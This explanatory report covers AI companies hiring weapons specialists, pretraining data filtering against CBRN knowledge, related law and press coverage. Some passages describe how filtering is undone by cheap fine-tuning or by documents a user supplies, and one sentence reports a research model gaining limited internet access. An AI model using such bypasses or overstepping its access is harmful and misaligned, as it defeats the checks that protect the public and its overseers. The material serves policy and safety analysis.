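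Filtering out whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. An unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The researchers could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

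Filters also make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note that O'Brien's biology classifier caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They also warn that large models might learn from the few hazardous documents a filter misses. In their method, dangerous material changes only a part of the model set aside for it, which the developers then delete.

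Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) built models with several removable parts, including one for virology and one for nuclear physics. A company could switch on the virology part for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Anthropic currently distinguishes between customers in a similar way by giving them different classifiers, but the knowledge stays in the model for all of them.

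Filtering training data is less durable once someone has both the model's weights and the missing data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Restoring the lost abilities took at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

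| Study | Parameters | Material removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size | CBRN | A third of the advantage over guessing lost | No significant loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Chance level on one version of the test | None observed |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | More forgotten than with filtering, for the same general ability | Learning about 6% slower |
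| Rathi and Radford | 61 million–1.8 billion | Medicine | Around chance on two sets of medical exam questions | None noticeable |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million–5 billion | Virology, nuclear physics and others | Similar to filtering | Small loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million–3 billion | Viral proteins | Worse predictions, especially in large models | Almost none |

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien's filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a user could by uploading a paper or letting the model search the web. The researchers argue that the model adds little in that case because the person could read the paper themselves, though a beginner might not understand it. Another technique that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics stopped the models from using the passages, but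 no defence worked against fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

It's unclear how well any of this would work in the largest models. O'Brien's team trained on 550 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the minimum that Anthropic and OpenAI report. Encouragingly, the three studies that compared models of different sizes found that removal had a greater effect in larger ones. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

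According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This is a problem for chemistry, because removing all of toxicology might work but would deprive pesticide chemists and poison-control doctors of a useful tool. In Chen's experiments, too, an overly strict filter did most of its damage to knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

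The companies already do some filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of a model whose weights it released. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "safety filtering", and Anthropic says it used filtering and classification for Opus 5. Even after filtering, both models contain enough knowledge that the companies apply their stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons.

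Filtering would still require specialists, because someone has to decide which documents are dangerous. O'Brien's team trained its classifier partly on examples labelled by experts, and Anthropic's researchers compiled a list of names associated with CBRN weapons.

### Khlaaf's objection to the nuclear classifier

Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of Anthropic's nuclear classifier is almost the opposite of Hare's. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and has a background in nuclear safety. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Gault (2025) covered the dispute for Wired in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf sees Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater",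 meaning that it only appears to offer protection.

She is probably right that Claude lacks the secrets, since the government withheld them even from the people building the classifier. Anthropic's account of the project doesn't include any findings from the government's year of red teaming, so the public has no evidence that Claude could have given anyone serious help.

But a model that has no secret information can still help an attacker by organising and explaining public facts, as the studies of beginners doing written biology tasks suggest. No comparable nuclear study seems to be public, and biology may be a poor guide to nuclear weapons because governments have kept so much about them secret.

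Models can also learn more than their developers expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. This example shows that a model may need little text to learn something, but it doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a secret weapon design.

Khlaaf's objection concerns what the model might reveal, but Anthropic can also use the classifier to see what its customers are trying to do. A customer who keeps asking how to build a nuclear weapon is worth investigating even if Claude's answers are worthless.

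Her argument applies much less to the jobs advertised in March. A great deal of dangerous knowledge about chemical weapons and explosives is already public, so a model can learn it without access to secrets.

### Could someone steal the knowledge?

Even if none of the specialist's knowledge reaches Claude or ChatGPT, some of it will be in the company's files. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting good data may become the main obstacle for someone who wants to retrain a model for harm. WMDP's questions and related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless. A dangerous collection would need expertise that is harder to find.

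Weapons specialists at an AI company could produce part of such a collection in the course of their work. A thief who took their marked test answers and labelled examples could train a freely available model on them, and the computing might cost less than a good laptop. As a precaution, O'Brien's team did not release the documents its filter had removed.

The danger depends on how much the specialists write down. A list of questions would help a thief less than a marking scheme, and a marking scheme less than a full set of correct answers. Companies can avoid creating some of the most sensitive files by testing with harmless substitutes, as Anthropic did with bacteriophages.

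A model without safeguards would be a more valuable target, because it can answer new questions. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models for testing, including one of Opus 5, and says it has security controls against weight theft. The company would make these versions whether or not it hired a chemical weapons specialist.

Someone could also bribe or threaten the specialists, or break into their email. They already had this knowledge before they joined, but hiring them may increase the risk if they leave a government laboratory with strict security for a company where colleagues need to share their work. A job title that includes "chemical weapons" also makes them easier for spies to find on LinkedIn.

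## Which laws and treaties cover this work?

By March 2026, laws in the European Union and California required the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons forbid countries to make such weapons, but neither sets rules for testing or guarding an AI model. Stephanie Hare was right about treaties but wrong about other regulation when she told the BBC that there was "no international treaty or other regulation for this type of work".

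### What the weapons treaties forbid

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). "Anyone" includes a terrorist group or a lone chemist as well as another government.

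The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. In February 2026 five European governments announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the head of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, replied that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. The chemical's source doesn't matter, so a new poison designed with an AI model's help would already fall under the convention.

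The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bans members from transferring biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Another article requires members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing or acquiring such weapons.

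Both conventions bind countries and apply to companies only through national law. The chemical convention's *Article VII National Implementation Measures* requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. An OPCW paper contains a model law for countries that begins "No person shall" and then repeats much of Article I almost word for word.

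In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly develop or possess a chemical weapon, or to knowingly help someone else do so. An employee of an AI company who deliberately helped a customer make nerve gas would be committing a crime. But if the company's chatbot gave the same help and nobody there noticed, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had the knowledge the law requires. Victims could try to sue the company for carelessness, but only after they had been harmed.

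The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* extended similar duties to every country, including those outside the conventions. It requires states to ban "non-State actors", meaning people and groups that act without a government's lawful authority, from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw assisting or financing these activities. According to a Chatham House briefing paper, these rules are binding because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace.

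The resolution comes closest to regulating knowledge. States must control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design such a weapon, if a treaty or a national control list covers it. But each country writes its own list, and the Council adopted the resolution 18 years before ChatGPT was released.

The two conventions and the resolution do not require anyone to test an AI model, check its conversations or protect its weights. OPCW inspectors routinely visit sites that make or handle certain chemicals, and an AI company that does neither has nothing to declare to them.

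These treaties have even less to do with the explosives in Anthropic's job title. An ordinary bomb is not a chemical weapon, because it harms people by its blast, and neither convention covers dirty bombs. Separate treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism require states to punish attackers and their accomplices. American law forbids teaching someone to make a bomb, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one.

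### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW has studied AI but has not made rules for it. A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 on the subject and published 16 recommendations in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Half of them concern the organisation's own staff and tools, such as using AI to process countries' declarations or train inspectors.

A few of the experts' proposals are closer to the work in the March advertisements. The experts wanted the OPCW to build partnerships with AI developers, many of whom may know little about the convention. They also proposed a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, to help national authorities recognise misuse. The manager Anthropic advertised for would look for much the same signs in the company's own traffic.

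The experts paid particular attention to companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially tools open to the public without identity checks. Such a company could verify users' identities, filter out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already do versions of all three, but a small software firm with a specialised chemistry tool may do none of them and is less likely to employ a weapons specialist.

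These are recommendations to the OPCW, and no company has to follow them. On 10 March, a week before the BBC's story, the OPCW's head told member states that its scientific advisers had not yet formally adopted the report and that he would endorse it afterwards. Germany's deputy representative welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). India (2026) took note of the recommendations and looked forward to consultations on how they would work in practice.

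A binding rule would be much harder to agree on. Any member can block an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention by voting against it, and the members include the United States, China and Russia. Cooperation is easier. The OPCW invited IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture to an expert meeting in April 2024, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that nearly 50 people from 31 countries attended a workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September 2026. A Chinese vice minister offered to help develop AI tools useful for prohibiting chemical weapons.

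### Laws in Europe, California and New York

Three laws deal directly with the risk that an AI model could help someone make a weapon. Whether each law covers a model depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
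| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendment | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model above a set threshold of training compute. The law's introduction lists CBRN risks as an example of systemic risk, including the possibility that a model makes weapons easier to develop.

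The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. Signatories also have to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators.

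The code also requires signatories' evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Suggested qualifications include a doctorate or several years of relevant work. Hiring a chemical weapons specialist is one obvious way to meet this requirement. An engineer like the one OpenAI advertised for could supply the technical skill, but someone else on the team would need to know about weapons.

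Hare had a point about enforcement in Europe, because when she spoke, the duties had applied for seven months but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

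California's law is more specific about weapons. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form. California's legislators therefore adopted a version of the sceptics' argument that only the danger a model adds should count.

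A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses such risks and what it does about them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which a weapons specialist would be well placed to notice.

The company still writes its own framework. California can penalise a developer for ignoring its own rules, but it does not approve those rules in advance or decide which tests are good enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the full set of duties.

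SB 53 is the Californian law behind Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

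### Why OpenAI wanted a "US person"

Much older rules already restrict who may do some of this work. In its advertisement, OpenAI warned that the researcher might need access to technology or technical data covered by two sets of American export controls:

- The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods, software and technology. They include certain chemicals, disease-causing organisms and laboratory equipment.
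- The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data needed to make or use them. Chemical warfare agents and military explosives are on the list.

Emailing a controlled file to another country is an export. Showing it to a foreign colleague in San Francisco can also count as an export, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The company might then need a government licence before the two employees could work together.

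OpenAI avoided this problem by accepting only "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. This excluded chemists on ordinary work visas, which made a small pool of candidates even smaller.

The controls generally do not apply to published information, so nobody needs a licence to discuss a chemistry textbook. The clause therefore suggests that OpenAI thought the researcher might see unpublished material, perhaps from a government or an outside expert. The clause may also have been a precaution, since OpenAI wrote only that the role "may require" such access.

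Export controls could also affect what a company puts into its models. If a model was trained on controlled data and reproduced it for a customer abroad, the company might have made an illegal export. There seems to be no public case of this, but the risk gives companies a legal reason, as well as a safety one, to keep a specialist's unpublished knowledge out of training.

People who deliberately break these rules can go to prison. The rules are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign governments and other unauthorised recipients, and they do not require OpenAI to run good tests.

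### The position in Washington

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on weapons risks from AI models. It had a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are not legally binding, though missing them would embarrass a company.

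Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
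- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models.

The third proposal would change the jobs advertised in March the most, because a government evaluator could monitor the specialist's work. Under Schiff's bill, the specialist's results would presumably become part of an application that officials could reject.

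Anthropic has also asked for regulation. In June, it published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US government. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it.

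The company wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". Critics make a similar point about companies that test their own models for weapons risks. The company did not say which method the government should use to stop a dangerous release. The options included fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The testing duties in these proposals do not cover chemical weapons. The four risks on Anthropic's list are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and said the list might need to change. The omission fits its view that causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks. Leaving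 them out is still surprising, because Anthropic had begun advertising for a chemical weapons manager in January.

The omission could matter if Congress follows the proposals closely. Anthropic would let a strong enough federal law replace state rules on testing for catastrophic risks. California's rules cover chemical weapons, so a federal law based on Anthropic's list might remove an existing duty.

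In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which was weaker in some respects than the June proposals. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The June proposals had listed court enforcement and licensing among several options. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

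### How much of Hare's claim stands

Hare's statement about treaties is still accurate, even after the OPCW's recommendations. Her statement about "other regulation" was too broad in March, because the European and Californian duties already applied to the companies she was discussing. It is even less accurate now that the Commission can impose fines.

She was closer to the truth if she meant that no public body supervises the specialists' work itself. A government can ask whether a company assessed the risk of chemical weapons and followed its own framework. Neither California nor New York tells a company which questions to ask a model, how to mark the answers or what score should delay a release. The European code goes further and calls for outside evaluators and qualified testers, but the company still chooses most of its tests and sets its own limits.

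Her claim is strongest for explosives. None of the three AI laws lists them alongside CBRN weapons, and a European regulator could address them only as part of a broader risk to public safety. Anthropic's own usage policy is still the most detailed set of rules for the explosives half of the job it advertised.

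## How did the press and the public react?

Most of the coverage in March 2026 repeated or built on the BBC's report. Readers and commentators responded with jokes, alarm, approval and suspicion. Some thought it inconsistent for Anthropic to guard against weapons while the US military was using Claude in a war. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over limits on military use, and that dispute influenced much of the coverage.

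### How the story spread

Many people first saw the listing on X, according to Mashable's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert. Here’s why* (2026). Some took it for a joke, while others thought of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally creates Skynet, an AI that turns on humanity. Mashable gave no dates or numbers for these posts, so it is unclear how common either reaction was or whether the posts came before the BBC's report.

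After the BBC's report and Semafor's summary of it, the German gaming site Mein-MMO covered the story in *One of the largest AI companies worldwide is looking for weapon experts*, which also appeared in English, translated by AI. The technology site Silicon Canals used the news as the starting point for a long critical essay.

The table covers twelve outlets in at least seven countries.

| Outlet | Main basis | New material |
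|---|---|---|
| Upstarts Media (Konrad) | Both companies' advertisements, and questions to the companies | The first known report, in January |
| BBC | The advertisements, Anthropic's response and Stephanie Hare | Expert criticism |
| Mashable | Anthropic's advertisement and spokesperson | A fuller statement, and reactions on X |
| Capacity | Both advertisements | A link to an earlier warning about terrorism by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
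| Cyber Daily | Both advertisements | The terms of OpenAI's military agreement |
| DIGIT, Scotland (Sim) | Anthropic's advertisement and Hare's comments | An impression of how many people were applying |
| Semafor | BBC | Very little |
| B2B News | BBC | Very little |
| MyJoyOnline, Ghana | BBC | None |
| The Jerusalem Post | BBC and Semafor | Background on the military's use of Claude |
| Mein-MMO | Mashable, the BBC and others | Background on AI misuse |
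| Silicon Canals | BBC | An argument about commercial motives |

Only Konrad, the BBC and Mashable are known to have asked the companies questions. Capacity, Cyber Daily and Sim quoted at least one advertisement directly, and the other six relied mainly on earlier coverage.

Sim wrote that the post seemed to be attracting relatively few candidates on LinkedIn. This is one of the few public signs of how the recruitment was going, but it is weak evidence because people could also apply through Anthropic's website.

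The BBC gave the top salary in OpenAI's advertisement as $455,000, a doubtful figure that Cyber Daily, B2B News and The Jerusalem Post also printed. The repetition helps to trace which outlets copied from others. Cyber Daily had quoted the advertisement at length but apparently took the salary from the BBC, unless OpenAI briefly published a version, now gone, that gave this figure. B2B News credited the figure to Reuters.

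Hare's criticism also seemed to come from more people as other outlets repeated it, although she was the only named source. The BBC wrote that some experts were alarmed, but quoted only her. The Jerusalem Post then reported that "researchers" had questioned the safety of giving weapons data to AI systems. Silicon Canals attributed her words to "tech researchers" and her point about treaties to "observers", without naming her.

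### Alarm, approval and suspicion

Hare worried mainly that weapons information might not be safe in AI systems and that no treaty or regulation covered the work. She also told the BBC, "All of this is happening out of sight."

She was right that outsiders can't see most of the work itself. Anthropic doesn't publish its detailed threat models for chemical weapons or the questions it uses to test for them. But her remark was odd, because both companies had advertised the jobs and their duties publicly, and both publish reports on the dangers of their new models.

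An independent evaluator who could read the unpublished results, as Anthropic itself proposed in June, would meet her objection without making them public.

Mein-MMO was more approving. It explained, under the heading "For the Protection of All", that Anthropic wanted to stop AI from assisting with weapons and was not arming anyone. Konrad had been relieved in January to find that the job was about preventing dirty bombs, though he wondered whether the vacancy meant the danger had grown. He pointed out that AI companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, so the listing was less surprising than it looked.

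Approval is reasonable, but hiring a specialist shows only that a company is trying, not that its protections work. Anthropic has published much less about the dangerous requests its classifiers miss than about the harmless ones they wrongly block, so the public has little basis for judging whether the new manager made anyone safer.

Silicon Canals suspected a commercial motive. The site argued that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts researchers, investors and partners, and that hiring a weapons expert signals seriousness "in a way that a policy paper or blog post cannot". The suspicion lasted into the summer, when The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reported that critics called the company a doomsayer.

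The timing makes a publicity stunt less likely. Anthropic had posted the job by 13 January, and hardly anyone noticed for two months. Konrad called both companies' postings "quiet". OpenAI's advertisement would have been even less effective as a stunt, since the title of an earlier version did not mention biology or chemistry.

Still, the attention may have helped Anthropic, though it had not sought it. In February, the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules that some people considered the strongest in the industry. According to Mashable, Anthropic said several factors had forced it to reconsider, including the government's preference for economic growth over safety regulation. News that it was hiring a weapons specialist may have reassured people who saw the revision as a retreat.

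An essay in Silicon Canals also charged Anthropic with inconsistency. It said that Anthropic publicly opposed autonomous weapons, yet the United States was using Claude in operations against Iran through software from the data-analysis company Palantir. The essay blamed commercial pressures and did not accuse anyone of hypocrisy. Whether the charge is fair depends on what Anthropic had refused to do.

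### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Amodei objected partly because the technology was not yet reliable enough, which left open the possibility that better AI might one day be acceptable.

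The quarrel grew out of a change in the Pentagon's contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline taken from a later court opinion:

- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. A supplier that agreed could not add restrictions beyond those in the law.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February.
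- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, meaning that the supplier or its product could endanger those systems. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day.
- 6 March: the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

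Hegseth and President Donald Trump had already publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic sued in March over what it called an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". The BBC's story about the vacancies appeared eleven days after the removal order.

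OpenAI's published terms looked similar to Anthropic's. According to Cyber Daily, OpenAI said the military could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes" automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The two companies may have differed over the wording or who would enforce the limits. Public accounts do not fully explain why the government accepted OpenAI's conditions but punished Anthropic for its own.

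Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. The Jerusalem Post, citing Semafor, reported that the United States had built it into systems deployed in the attack on Iran. Mashable wrote that some people in the Pentagon were finding Claude hard to give up. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Nine days later, officials were still moving classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

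Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no sound reason to believe it would sabotage its own model.

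Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. But the government could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The two-to-one majority relied on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

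The two rulings conflict less in practice than the headlines suggested. Together, they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but stop the government from punishing Anthropic more widely. But the judges disagreed about whether the government had good reason to distrust the company, which could affect other suppliers that refuse a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request eight days later, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former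 U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider…*. The court appears to have made no public decision on the request by early December.

### Was it inconsistent?

The Pentagon is a known customer with a contract, and the dispute was about what it could do. The manager Anthropic advertised for would deal mainly with people the company usually can't identify and who might want help with a serious crime. A company can help a government analyse intelligence and refuse to help a stranger make nerve gas without contradicting itself.

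The reported uses of Claude also did not clearly break Anthropic's two conditions. The Jerusalem Post described intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and modelling of battle scenarios. Anthropic had never promised to stay out of war, though people may still object to an AI company taking part in any of these activities.

The charge is weakest for chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans its member governments from making them. It is stronger for explosives, which armies use lawfully. Anthropic's usage policy allows exceptions for some government customers, so the company could block a question from an ordinary user and answer the same question from a military engineer. Countries similarly license some people to handle explosives and prosecute others for it, but that won't reassure someone who fears governments more than lone attackers.

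Some coverage blurred this distinction. Silicon Canals wrote that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk "over concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance". Those concerns were Anthropic's, and the Pentagon objected that the company would not drop them.

### Checking the coverage

The least accurate account was gentic.news' *Anthropic Seeks Chemical Weapons Expert for AI Safety Team*, which was based on a post on X. It gave the job title as "CBRN Specialist", which appears on no known copy of the advertisement, and placed the job on Anthropic's Preparedness team. Preparedness is the name of OpenAI's team, and the article also attributed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to Anthropic. It said the danger lay with future models, although Anthropic had said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that a model it was already releasing could give serious help with CBRN weapons.

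Other outlets made smaller mistakes.

| Claim | Outlet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic "hires" a weapons or explosives expert | Headlines in Semafor and B2B News | The company was advertising and has announced no appointment |
| Anthropic "scrambles" to prevent misuse | Capacity | It had been advertising for two months |
| Applicants needed a PhD | Sim | Anthropic required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience |
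| Both companies wanted chemical weapons experts | Headlines by Konrad and Cyber Daily | OpenAI mainly wanted machine-learning skills |
| International bodies had not seriously discussed how the chemical weapons treaty applies to AI models | Silicon Canals | The treaty's own organisation had a group of experts studying AI throughout 2025 |

The first two errors made ordinary recruitment look like a response to an emergency. B2B News reinforced this impression by saying that the war with Iran and American actions in Venezuela made the hiring more urgent. Anthropic posted the job six weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, so neither the war nor the public quarrel is likely to have prompted it. Cyber Daily was right that the LinkedIn advertisement was about a week old, but readers could not tell from this that an earlier copy existed.

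All twelve outlets nevertheless reported that the purpose was to prevent misuse.

The Jerusalem Post paraphrased a broader criticism from the BBC, that AI leaders kept warning their technology might threaten humanity but had made no effort to slow its development. This was a fair description of the leading companies in March, but it is now out of date.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

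Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The manager it had advertised for in January would help build such filters for chemical weapons and explosives.

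These pauses are short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The companies have now made some attempt to slow down, but so far they have not slowed AI progress by much.

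## Who else is hiring weapons specialists, and where do they come from?

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has advertised for similar specialists to Anthropic. Microsoft, Meta and xAI have mostly wanted engineers who can test for weapons risks, and no comparable vacancy is known at the leading Chinese developers. The most likely candidates have worked for governments, armed forces or international inspectorates, and AI companies can usually pay them more. It is less clear how many have joined AI companies.

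### Anthropic's other vacancies

Anthropic was recruiting in this field at least a year before the BBC's report. Its advertisement for a *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms* was online by February 2025. In mid-2025 the company advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, offering $315,000 to $340,000 for a nuclear specialist who could also build machine-learning systems. Some of the duties, such as using sensor data to detect nuclear material, had little to do with Claude. A copy of a third advertisement, for a *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, is dated 7 March 2026, ten days before the BBC's story. Anthropic wanted someone with deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence to investigate misuse of its models.

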